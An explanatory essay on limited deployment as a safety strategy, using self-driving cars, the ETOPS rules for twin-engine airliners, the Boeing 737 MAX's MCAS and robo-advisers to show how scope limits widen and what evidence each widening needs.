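# Limited deployment as a safety strategy, and how the limits widen

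## What a scope limit is and what evidence it needs

Limited deployment is the release of a technology under restrictions that its developer or a regulator expects to relax later. The restrictions limit the harm the technology can do while people learn how often it fails. Self-driving cars were deployed this way. In 2015, developers tested them on public roads almost always with a trained operator behind the wheel, ready to take over, according to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND. By the end of October 2023, cars from Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, had driven 7.14 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles with no human driver, either aboard or remote. That figure comes from Waymo employees Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023).

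The operator behind the wheel was a scope limit, which is a restriction on where a system runs, who uses it, what it may do or how closely a human supervises it. Removing the operator was an expansion, which is any widening of a scope limit, whether or not evidence supports it. Scope creep is an expansion that happens without a new safety decision based on evidence about the new scope. It can happen without carelessness or a broken rule. For example, a developer changes a default setting, or users find that a feature also works somewhere else, and the exception gradually becomes normal. The term describes only how the expansion happened, so scope creep may turn out to be harmless.

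An evidence gate is a condition, set in advance, that someone must show has been met before a scope limit widens, such as "no injury crash in 5 million miles on these streets." A team's feeling that it is ready does not count as an evidence gate. Rollback means restoring a scope limit after widening it.

### Five dimensions of scope

Scope can widen along at least five dimensions, and an example of each shows how different the steps can be.

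| Dimension | Narrower scope | Wider scope |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A medical program renews prescriptions that a doctor wrote earlier | It also diagnoses new complaints |
| Environment | A car drives itself on city streets | It also drives itself on freeways, as Waymo's now do |
| Users | Only the developer's staff use an AI model | Anyone with an account can use it |
| Actions permitted | A coding agent, an AI program that writes software, proposes edits | It also runs commands on the user's computer |
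| Human supervision | A driver watches the road while the car steers | The car drives with nobody at the wheel |

Engineers call the environment an automated driving system is designed for, including the roads, speeds and weather, its operational design domain (ODD). Cars also differ in how much human supervision they need. With driver assistance, which is Level 2 on the scale of the engineering society SAE, the car steers and brakes, but a human must watch the road and remains responsible. A driverless car operates with no human inside who has to take over. For software, the usual form of supervision is human approval, which means a person must agree to an action before the system carries it out.

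A deployment can have a narrow limit on one dimension and a very wide one on another. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines internal deployment, in which an AI system is available only within the company that developed it. This is about as narrow as a limit on users can be. But the internal version may have different safeguards and permissions from the one customers see, and staff may use it for the company's most valuable tasks, including AI research. Judging the system's risk therefore requires knowing what it may do and who checks it, as well as who uses it.

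### Limits in the product and limits on paper

Some scope limits are built into a product, while others are only stated. A car enforces a limit if its software won't engage outside a mapped area. If the manual restricts a feature to divided highways but the feature switches on anywhere, the limit is only stated. The same is true of a clause in a software contract that forbids certain uses. Many products fall in between, with a warning that the user can dismiss.

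When the product enforces a scope limit, someone has to change the product to widen it. Evidence can be required before that change, and there is a record of when the scope changed. When the limit is only stated in the manual, users determine the real scope without any such check, and the developer may have no data on use outside the limit. The drawback of enforcement is that a single software update can lift the limit for a whole fleet overnight, though another update can quickly restore it.

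Some limits are only assumptions the developers have made, neither enforced nor stated. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recall that Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as "Sydney", behaved erratically in long conversations. Its developers had evidently not expected anyone to chat for more than a handful of turns.

The European Union's AI Act makes stated limits a legal concept. *Article 3* defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends for a system, including the setting and circumstances of that use. The provider specifies this purpose in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour.

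The EU AI Act's counterpart to expansion is "substantial modification". This is a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter the intended purpose that the assessment covered. A high-risk system that undergoes such a change needs a new conformity assessment, so the rule is close to an evidence gate in law.

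Both definitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July that amends the Act, left their wording unchanged. However, it postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, which give the definitions their force. These now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers. Systems on the market before those dates mostly stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. Because that test mentions only design, a provider who offers an unchanged system for a wider use might keep the exemption, even though a change of intended purpose can count as a substantial modification elsewhere in the Act.

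In one area, the law now applies regardless of a system's stated purpose. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems whose providers never intended such output, if the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably. A sentence in the terms of use is unlikely to satisfy that test on its own, so the provider needs a limit that works in practice.

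### The case for starting small

A mistake in a small deployment reaches fewer people, and the deployment is easier to reverse because fewer customers depend on it. The developer also learns things from use that no laboratory test would have revealed. On similar grounds, Kalra and Paddock thought that pilot studies might be an essential step between testing autonomous cars and selling them widely, and they wanted regulation designed from the outset to change as knowledge comes in. Limited deployment is slow, however. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe self-driving development as a loop in which better technology allowed driving in more realistic conditions, which yielded better data, which improved the technology. The loop took more than two decades because safety limited how much larger each round could be than the one before. This approach assumes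 that what a developer learns in one round is relevant to the next.

### Why evidence may not carry over

A clean record is often only partly relevant to the next round, because a wider scope brings in conditions that the record doesn't cover. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) divides driving data into "operational slices". One example slice is dry daytime city driving at junctions with traffic signals, at 10 to 15 metres per second, under version 5.2 of the software. Driving that differs only in its speed band belongs to a separate slice. Speed matters because a car's stopping distance grows roughly with the square of its speed, so the same half-second of hesitation has different consequences in the two slices.

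A change of setting can also expose an existing flaw. The health-records company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in internal validation. Narayanan and Kapoor recount in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. Historical records contain that information, but it doesn't exist yet when a warning would be useful.

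Removing a human supervisor raises a harder problem, because a record made with a safety operator aboard reflects both the car and the operator. Analysts have to reconstruct what the car would have done if the operator had not intervened. Developers do this after incidents, but Salako and Muhammad caution that such reconstructions depend on the model used and may not be definitive. Counting the operator's interventions does not solve the problem. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that a falling trend in takeovers is useful for planning but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims. The same problem arises for any system whose errors a doctor or a code reviewer has been catching.

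The log also needs to distinguish between types of failure. A monitor that decides whether a car should brake can fail by braking needlessly or by failing to brake, and a coarse log may record both as failures. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors who try to use such data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The mix of failures matters as much as the total for an expansion, because a needless hard stop that annoys people on a slow street could cause a collision on a freeway.

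### The rule of three

Suppose that none of these problems arises and the developer has a clean record from exactly the right conditions. How much does it prove? Let each of n independent trials, for example each mile of driving, have the same probability p of a failure. One mile passes without failure with probability 1 − p, and all n miles do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

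(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. It gives a ceiling for the true rate, which may be far lower. If the rate were above 3/n, a clean record would occur less than one time in twenty. Drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age group or sex. Each subgroup has its own, smaller n.

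The same goes for roads. If a car has driven 100 million city miles and 1 million freeway miles without a death, the city record bounds the death rate at 3 per 100 million miles, while the freeway record bounds it at only 300 per 100 million. Pooling the two gives a bound of 3 per 101 million, which looks slightly better than the city figure alone but hides the hundredfold difference in evidence. Pooling is valid only if the two rates are equal, which is the point in question. The car could also have this freeway record by chance. If the true freeway rate were one death per million miles, about 33 times the city bound, there would still be about a 37% chance of no deaths in the first million miles.

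### How many miles a death rate takes

Kalra and Paddock used the same calculation to work out how far a fleet of autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The distance is about 275 million miles, which is 3 divided by that rate. A hundred cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover it. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015.

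The developer needs far more miles to estimate the rate within a given margin, or to show that the cars are better than human drivers.

| What the miles must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, given a clean record | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
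| Rate 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure in the last row also gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The first row assumes no deaths; with one death, the required distance would rise from 275 million miles to roughly 435 million, by the report's formula for an imperfect record.

Even if nobody had died in Waymo's 7.14 million driverless miles, that record would only put an upper limit on the death rate of about 42 per 100 million miles, nearly forty times the human figure. A record of that length can already provide some evidence about injuries and crashes, which are more common. An evidence gate for a small deployment therefore has to rest on those events, plus an argument that fewer injuries and crashes also mean fewer deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove safety by driving alone,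 and that they would have to supplement road miles with simulation, scenario tests and other methods. They expected some uncertainty to remain even then.

The calculation also needs a comparator, the standard for judging a system's safety. Here it is the average for all US driving, including drunk driving. That average changes over time, and in 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. A system with a narrow scope needs a narrower comparator. Kalra and Paddock chose the national average because they had in mind cars that can drive anywhere, and they point out that cars with more limited automation would need a different human benchmark. A car confined to city streets should be compared with human drivers on city streets, and the comparator has to change again when the car moves to the freeway.

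### When the software changes

The rule of three assumes that the software and the conditions stay the same. Zhao and colleagues make this point about the RAND calculation, which applies to an unchanging vehicle in statistically unchanging conditions, whereas developers update their cars and move them to new places while the miles accumulate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) draws the strict conclusion that road testing supports a reliability claim only for the software version that did the driving, and that every version needs some road testing of its own. Read literally, that resets n to zero with each update, and no developer is going to freeze its software for 12.5 years.

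One way out is to give credit for what assessors know before the road test begins. Zhao and colleagues do this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states a limited prior belief, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its engineering target, and the method then works out the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with that belief and the road data. Suppose the target is a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers. Their theorem then implies that about 69 million death-free miles are enough for 95% confidence that the car is no worse than a human, a quarter of the RAND figure. (The two kinds of confidence do not mean the same thing. This one is a probability about the car's failure rate, while RAND's describes how often a bad car would pass the test.)

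The reduction depends on how well supported the 90% prior belief is. Zhao and colleagues suggest that support could come from verifying simple safety subsystems that do not depend on machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. This helps with software updates, since the subsystem can stay fixed while the rest changes. It helps less with a new environment, because stopping in the lane may be safe on a city street but dangerous on a freeway, so the prior belief also needs fresh support.

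Another approach requires less evidence at each stage. Salako and Muhammad summarise work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping", which ties each stage of a deployment to a cautious estimate of the chance that the next stretch of operation will be free of failures. Exposure starts small and grows as the failure-free record does. The rule of three helps show why this can work. After 10 million city miles without a failure, the ceiling is 3 failures per 10 million miles, so another million miles of the same driving should bring no more than 0.3 failures on average. That is a reasonable basis for adding cars in the same city, but it gives no comparable figure for the first million miles on a freeway, where n is still zero.

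## Twin-engine airliners over oceans and the Boeing 737 MAX

For decades, US rules kept twin-engine airliners close to airports because an aircraft that has lost one of its two engines has no backup left. Regulators then widened the limit in steps, and from 1988 they required a measured rate of engine failure for each step. Boeing gave one of the 737 MAX's flight-control functions a wider role and more power during development without a comparable requirement for evidence, and two of the aircraft crashed.

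### The 60-minute rule

In 1936, US rules required a usable landing field at least every 100 miles along a route. From 1953, airliners with two or three engines had to stay within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, flying in still air at the speed they could hold with one engine out. *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes this history. The agency exempted three-engine aircraft in 1964 but kept the limit for twin-engine aircraft because their engines were not yet reliable enough. The rule also applied over land, but it mattered most over oceans, where it forced detours or made a route impossible.

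The rule let the FAA authorise exceptions, and in 1977 the agency allowed some twins in the Caribbean to fly up to 75 minutes from an airport. By the early 1980s, new twins could match the payload and range of many older aircraft with three or four engines, and airlines wanted to fly them to Europe. The programme that followed was called ETOPS, which now stands for "extended operations".

### From 120 minutes to 180 and beyond

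The first general extension, to 120 minutes, came in June 1985 and did not require a fixed engine shutdown rate. Under the FAA's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985), FAA specialists had to judge that the chance of losing both engines from independent causes was at most 1 in 100 million per hour. For design faults alone, the limit was 1 in a billion. They normally wanted a record of at least 250,000 engine-hours from the world fleet of that aircraft and engine, with each hour a twin flies counting as two engine-hours. They also reviewed each significant failure and checked that the manufacturer had a remedy for it. The FAA called this the "fix all problems" approach in a later proposal for new rules, *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003).

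Numerical thresholds arrived with the 180-minute step in December 1988. They count in-flight shutdowns, whether the engine failed or the crew switched it off.

| Maximum time from an airport | First allowed | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1985 | No fixed rate at first, about 0.05 from 1988 |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 |
| 207 minutes, North Pacific only | 2000 | No new rate, but the airline had to hold 180-minute approval |
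| 240 minutes or more, in specified areas | 2007 | 0.01 |

The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, an appendix to its airworthiness standards, now contains the 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01 thresholds. A manufacturer whose engines miss the 180-minute rate can still get approval by showing that specific changes would achieve it, and the approval then requires those changes. An aircraft between 0.05 and 0.02 can be approved for 120 minutes on similar terms.

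The extension to 207 minutes had the least new evidence behind it. Airlines asked to extend the 180-minute limit by 15 percent, and the FAA agreed, but only for flights where weather or airport conditions ruled out a normal 180-minute route.

Each airline also had to qualify, however reliable its engines were. For 120-minute approval, it needed 12 consecutive months of experience with that combination of aircraft and engine. For 180-minute approval, it needed another 12 months of flying under the 120-minute limit. Its mechanics had to track oil consumption and engine condition, inspect the aircraft before each ocean flight, and confirm that a repair had worked before the aircraft went far from an airport. The airline also had to fly a validation flight, on which its crew dealt with emergencies such as the loss of an engine unless the FAA had already watched them do so in a simulator.

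The FAA later relaxed its requirement for service experience. In 1994 it issued special conditions that allowed the Boeing 777 to receive 180-minute approval at certification, without a service record. The manufacturer instead had to show that it had designed out the faults of its earlier aircraft, and then run demanding ground and flight tests, including maximum-length diversions on one engine. Airlines gained a similar shortcut, and most new airline approvals used it by 2008, according to the FAA's guidance of that year. Both shortcuts replace experience under the narrower limits with tests under the wider ones. Those tests can be more relevant evidence, provided that they include the failures that will occur in service.

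### When the shutdown rate rises

The FAA tracks the shutdown rate of each world fleet as a rolling 12-month average. If the rate rises above its target, the FAA asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it. According to the final rule, *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the agency can then issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order that may require repairs or withdraw the aircraft's ETOPS approval.

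An airline's own engine shutdown rate can also trigger a review. The threshold is 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for approvals up to 120 minutes, 0.03 for approvals up to 180 minutes and 0.02 for longer ones. An airline that exceeds its threshold must look for a systemic or common cause and report its findings to the FAA within 30 days. If its maintenance or procedures are to blame, the FAA may reduce how far its planes can fly from an airport, or revoke the approval until the airline has corrected the problem. The rules therefore provide in advance for partial as well as full rollback.

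The FAA promised not to revoke an airline's approval to fly twins on long overwater routes solely because of a high engine shutdown rate. Airlines had worried that they would lose their routes over one piece of bad luck. Ten twins that each fly ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours in a year, so a single shutdown gives a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, and it stays in the average for 12 months.

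The thresholds also eased the pressure on airlines. Before they existed, the FAA kept requiring more modifications as new problems appeared in service, and several airlines objected. From 1990 it mandated further changes to approved aircraft only if the fleet was missing its reliability target or some other unsafe condition arose.

Reliability still improved. Before ETOPS, the FAA had thought 0.02 was the best rate the industry could reach. By 2007 rates had fallen to 0.01 or lower, which the agency credited to design changes and aggressive maintenance aimed at keeping fleets under the ETOPS maximum. Meanwhile, ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month worldwide in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004.

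### Losing both engines on a seven-hour flight

Consider a seven-hour flight with engines exactly at the 180-minute threshold. A rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours is 0.00002 per engine-hour. Either engine may fail first, at any time in the seven hours, so the probability of a first failure is about

2 × 7 × 0.00002 = 0.00028

The crew then heads for an airport up to three hours away. The probability that the remaining engine fails on the way is

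3 × 0.00002 = 0.00006

If the two failures are independent, the probability of both is the product:

0.00028 × 0.00006 ≈ 0.000000017

That is about 1.7 per 100 million flights, or 2.4 per billion flight hours. The hourly rate is roughly a quarter of the 1985 ceiling for independent failures.

For a rate of 0.05 and a two-hour diversion, the same calculation gives 7 in 100 million flights, exactly the 1985 ceiling. For a rate of 0.01 and a four-hour diversion, it gives about 0.6 in 100 million. So the calculated risk at the threshold fell when a wider limit came with a stricter rate. The 207-minute step kept the 0.02 rate, so the calculated risk was slightly higher than at 180 minutes, about 1.9 in 100 million. The shutdown rate enters the product twice, so halving it cuts the risk to a quarter, while doubling the diversion time only doubles the risk. The FAA used this relationship in 2003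 to justify going beyond 180 minutes.

The three-hour figure overstates the risk, because an aircraft is that far from an airport for only part of its route. But using the same failure rate for the second engine understates the risk, because that engine has to work harder after the first one fails, and may fail too if it is worn.

No airline could have measured the rate of double failures directly. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 million flight hours without a double failure to bound the rate at 1 in 100 million per hour. Single shutdowns are common enough to count, so the FAA measured their rate and used it to calculate the rate of double failures. Even the sample of single shutdowns could be small. At a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, a fleet would record only five shutdowns on average in 250,000 engine-hours, and a fleet with a true rate of 0.03 would have about a one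 in four chance of recording five or fewer. The engineers' examination of the cause of each shutdown had to compensate for this uncertainty.

### The same mistake on both engines

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. In 1983, mechanics working on an Eastern Air Lines L-1011, a three-engine jet, fitted a small part called a chip detector to each engine without its oil seals. All three engines leaked oil. The crew shut one down and turned back towards Miami, and then the other two stopped. They restarted the first engine in time to land. A calculation that assumed independent failures would have put the chance of losing all three close to zero.

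Such cases dominate the risk even if they are a very small share of shutdowns. Suppose that one shutdown in 100 has a cause that also stops the other engine on the same flight. The probability of losing both is then 0.00028 × 0.01, or 2.8 in a million flights, nearly 170 times the earlier result. If only one shutdown in about 17,000 had such a cause, the risk from shared causes would still equal the risk from independent failures. More reliable engines do little to reduce this risk, because a mechanic can make the same mistake on both engines, even if they would otherwise never fail.

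The FAA's 2003 proposal acknowledged that the biggest threats to long-range flight were failures with a common cause, failures that cascade from one engine to the next, and running out of fuel. Two twin-engine airliners had already run out of fuel and glided to a landing: an Air Canada 767 at Gimli, Manitoba, in 1983, after ground staff loaded too little fuel, and an Air Transat A330 in the Azores in 2001, after a fuel leak that its crew did not recognise. The engines' shutdown rate had not indicated the risk of either incident.

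The FAA therefore added rules that no shutdown threshold could replace. Airlines must avoid scheduling the same work on both engines during one maintenance visit. If they can't, either different mechanics must do the two jobs or a second qualified person must directly supervise. In both cases, someone must verify the work before the aircraft enters the remote part of its route. ETOPS also covers dangers unrelated to engines. For example, a cargo fire suppression system must last for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes.

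### How MCAS grew

The 737 MAX is a recent version of an airliner that first flew in 1967. Its engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit further forward and higher. At steep angles to the oncoming air, they produce extra lift that makes the nose easier to pull up. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. MCAS is software that pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

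Boeing first designed MCAS for a rare situation, a tight turn at high speed. It would act only when both the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the g-force on the aircraft were high, so a faulty angle-of-attack sensor could not set it off alone. This first version could move the stabiliser by no more than about 0.6 degrees.

Early in 2016, flight tests revealed a similar handling problem at low speed, close to a stall, and Boeing extended MCAS to deal with it. Slower air exerts less force on the tail, so the stabiliser had to move further to have the same effect, and Boeing raised the limit on its movement by MCAS to 2.5 degrees. Approaching a stall at low speed involves no unusual g-force, so Boeing also dropped the g-force condition for activating MCAS. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.

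The extension widened both the environment in which MCAS operated and the action it could take. It also removed the safeguard that had required two signals to agree, which is like assuming in an ETOPS calculation that the aircraft has a second engine when it does not. If a pilot countered MCAS with the electric trim switches, the system reset, and it pushed the nose down again a few seconds later if the sensor still gave a high reading. In its review of the aircraft, the FAA listed the single sensor first and these repeated commands second among the safety issues.

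All of this happened during development. The narrow version never carried airline passengers, so it had no service record that anyone could mistake for evidence about the wider version. But the early description of MCAS as a minor function for extreme manoeuvres persisted after it was no longer accurate.

### What the reviews found

Boeing's engineers considered the safety of the larger version and concluded that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they had already trained for, and would correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had left out the most important case, a false reading from an angle-of-attack sensor. Such a reading also sets off other alarms, which make the fault harder to diagnose. According to the House Committee on Transportation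 and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety decision about the wider scope therefore rested on a belief about pilots that it had not tested properly and had some reason to doubt.

The FAA, which delegates much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer, was badly placed to notice. After the crashes it convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities. The panel concluded in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the FAA knew too little about what MCAS did, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's work on it properly. It also found "undue pressures" on the Boeing staff who did certification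 work for the agency, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew Boeing had expanded MCAS, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not.

Airline pilots knew even less about MCAS. In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to leave it out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. The reasoning was that pilots would almost never encounter MCAS because it worked far outside normal flight, but this was accurate only for the original version. Boeing also had a commercial interest in keeping training short. It had agreed to cut its price to Southwest Airlines by $1 million per aircraft if the MAX needed simulator training.

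The technical review faulted both Boeing and the FAA, and found that Boeing had withheld key information from pilots and regulators, according to PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019). In a report written by its Democratic majority staff, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA.

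### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed about twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. The two crashes killed 346 people in total, based on the figures in JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

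Indonesia's accident investigators reported in 2019 that a miscalibrated sensor on the Lion Air jet had read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the captain countered it more than twenty times before the crew lost control. The same thing had happened on the aircraft's previous flight, with a third pilot in the cockpit. That crew survived by switching off the motor that moves the stabiliser. The investigators' list of contributing factors included the reliance on one sensor, the assumptions about how pilots would respond and the missing information in the manual. They also found faults in maintenance and in the crew's handling of the emergency.

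After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The Ethiopian Airlines crew did switch off the stabiliser motor, but at their high speed they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS in their final report in 2022. American and French investigators agreed about its role but objected that the report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. The crew's errors do not justify Boeing's assumption, because the safety case depended on ordinary pilots handling the fault correctly.

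The FAA had reason to act before the second crash. In December 2018 it estimated that the fleet would suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if MCAS stayed as it was, a figure the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure later made public. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The ETOPS rules set engine-shutdown rates at which an airline or manufacturer had to explain itself, but MCAS had no such trigger. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019.

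The FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, with much of the lost limit on MCAS restored. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and the pilot can always overcome it by pulling back on the controls. Pilots must also train in a simulator for an MCAS failure.

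## Robo-advisers and their human advisers

A robo-adviser is an online service that chooses a client's investments by formula and then manages them automatically. Some are hybrids, which also give clients access to a human adviser. In the United States, firms mostly started with automated services and added human advisers later, rather than starting with advisers and removing them as the software improved. Betterment and Charles Schwab both did this. Vanguard started with a hybrid, but it kept that service open when it added an all-digital one in 2020.

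### How a robo-adviser works

A new client answers an online questionnaire about age, income, goals, when they will need the money and how large a loss they could tolerate. Software converts the answers into a risk score and matches the score to a ready-made portfolio. A product manager at the brokerage Robinhood told Roberts, for *Should you trust AI to manage your money?* (2026), that earlier robo-advisers simply sorted customers into about 20 baskets of exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares and usually track an index.

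The theory behind these portfolios is mean-variance optimisation, which Harry Markowitz published in 1952. It looks for the mix with the highest expected return at a given level of risk, and it measures risk by how much returns vary. For two funds with volatilities σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, a portfolio with a share w in the first fund has

variance = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

If both funds have a volatility of 20% and their correlation is 0.5, an equal split has a variance of 0.03, or a volatility of about 17%. If the funds also have the same expected return, the client lowers the risk without giving up any expected return. However, the inputs are estimates from past prices, and D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, point out that extreme returns are more common than the theory assumes.

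After the first purchase, the software rebalances. Suppose a client holds $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds, and the shares rise by 20%. Shares now make up 64% of the portfolio, so the software sells $4,800 of them and buys bonds to get back to 60%.

Many services also offer tax-loss harvesting. The software sells an investment that has fallen below its purchase price, so that the client can set the loss against taxable gains, and replaces it with something similar. US tax law defers the loss if the client buys a substantially identical investment within 30 days before or after the sale, which is then called a "wash sale". The software has to check for such purchases across all of the client's accounts.

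Robo-advisers do a narrow task, with written rules, a short list of permitted funds and no need to predict which company will do well. They also have a market, because human advisers cost too much for clients with little to invest. Their weak point is the questionnaire. A human adviser may learn in conversation that a client is about to buy a house, but the software has only the answers to questions its designers thought to ask.

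### Did firms remove the humans?

Betterment opened in 2010 as an automated service. In early 2017 it announced two plans with human advisers, one for clients with at least $100,000 and the other for clients with at least $250,000. Reuters' *Charles Schwab launches hybrid human-robo financial advice* (2017) called this a surprising shift, because robo-advisers had relied on automation to reach people the industry considered too expensive to serve.

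Schwab launched its automated service, Intelligent Portfolios, in 2015. In March 2017 it added a hybrid for clients with at least $25,000, which offered a financial and retirement plan and unlimited access to an adviser by phone or video. The fee was 0.28% of assets a year, or $70 for the smallest account, which would not pay for much of an adviser's time. In 2019 Schwab introduced a later version, Intelligent Portfolios Premium, which cost $300 at the start and then $30 a month. The monthly fee came to 1.44% a year on $25,000, but it was lower than the old fee for clients with more than about $129,000.

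Schwab closed Premium in early 2026 and kept the automated service. It said clients now had other ways to get financial planning from the firm (InvestmentNews, *As Schwab shutters hybrid robo*, 2025). It did not say the software had become good enough to replace the advisers. Fully automated services were closing too. JPMorgan ended its robo-adviser in 2024, citing weak demand, and U.S. Bank closed its Automated Investor in 2025.

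Vanguard's hybrid service, Personal Advisor Services, had clients by 2014 and opened widely in 2015. *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) reports that it managed $115 billion by February 2019, more than all other robo-advisers combined. Vanguard's later all-digital service accepted smaller accounts.

| Firm and change | What widened | Likely driver |
|---|---|---|
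| Betterment adds advisers, 2017 | Clients and tasks: planning for wealthier people | Competition from large brokerages |
| Schwab adds advisers, 2017 | Tasks: financial and retirement plans | The same competition, from the other side |
| Vanguard adds an all-digital service, 2020 | Clients: smaller accounts, with less human supervision | The cost of advisers |
| Wealthfront, an automated rival, offers portfolios of individual shares | Products: shares as well as funds | More losses to harvest for tax |
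| Schwab closes Premium, 2026 | Supervision: the remaining robo-adviser has no adviser attached | Overlap with Schwab's other planning services |

The human adviser in a hybrid service also does a different job from the safety operator in a self-driving car. At Vanguard, an algorithm assigns the client to one of five "glide paths", which are schedules for changing the mix of investments over time. An adviser explains the plan, and the client accepts or declines it. The software then trades automatically and checks the portfolio every quarter, without the adviser approving each trade. The adviser mainly reassures clients and helps with matters the algorithm does not handle, such as cash flow, tax and estate planning. Adding advisers therefore allowed Betterment and Schwab to offer more services to richer clients, but it did not add a check on the software's trades.

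### What happened to clients' portfolios

D'Acunto and his colleagues studied a tool that an Indian brokerage introduced in July 2015. It used three years of daily prices to calculate the best weights for a client's shares, and could add as many as 15 widely traded shares. Clients still had to approve the recommended trades, but they could place them all with one click.

The results depended on how well diversified the investor already was. Investors who had held one or two stocks roughly doubled that number, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better relative to the market. Those with more than ten stocks saw no significant improvement in performance, but they traded more. Across all users, monthly trading fees rose by 155 rupees, or about 15%, and the brokerage collects those fees whether or not the client gains. Users' tendency to sell winning shares while holding on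 to losing ones also fell by about 30%.

These results come from comparing the same people before and after they used the tool, and someone who tries it may have been planning to change their portfolio anyway. To address this, D'Acunto and colleagues used a marketing campaign in which the brokerage's human advisers phoned clients to promote the tool. They compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients who missed a call on the same day. Most of the results held up, but the fall in volatility did not. The comparison is still imperfect because the first group leaves out clients who answered but weren't interested.

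The brokerage had started the campaign because its technology team thought the tool was ready for broad use, not because the tool had met a set standard of evidence. The researchers' results arrived only after clients had been using the tool for months.

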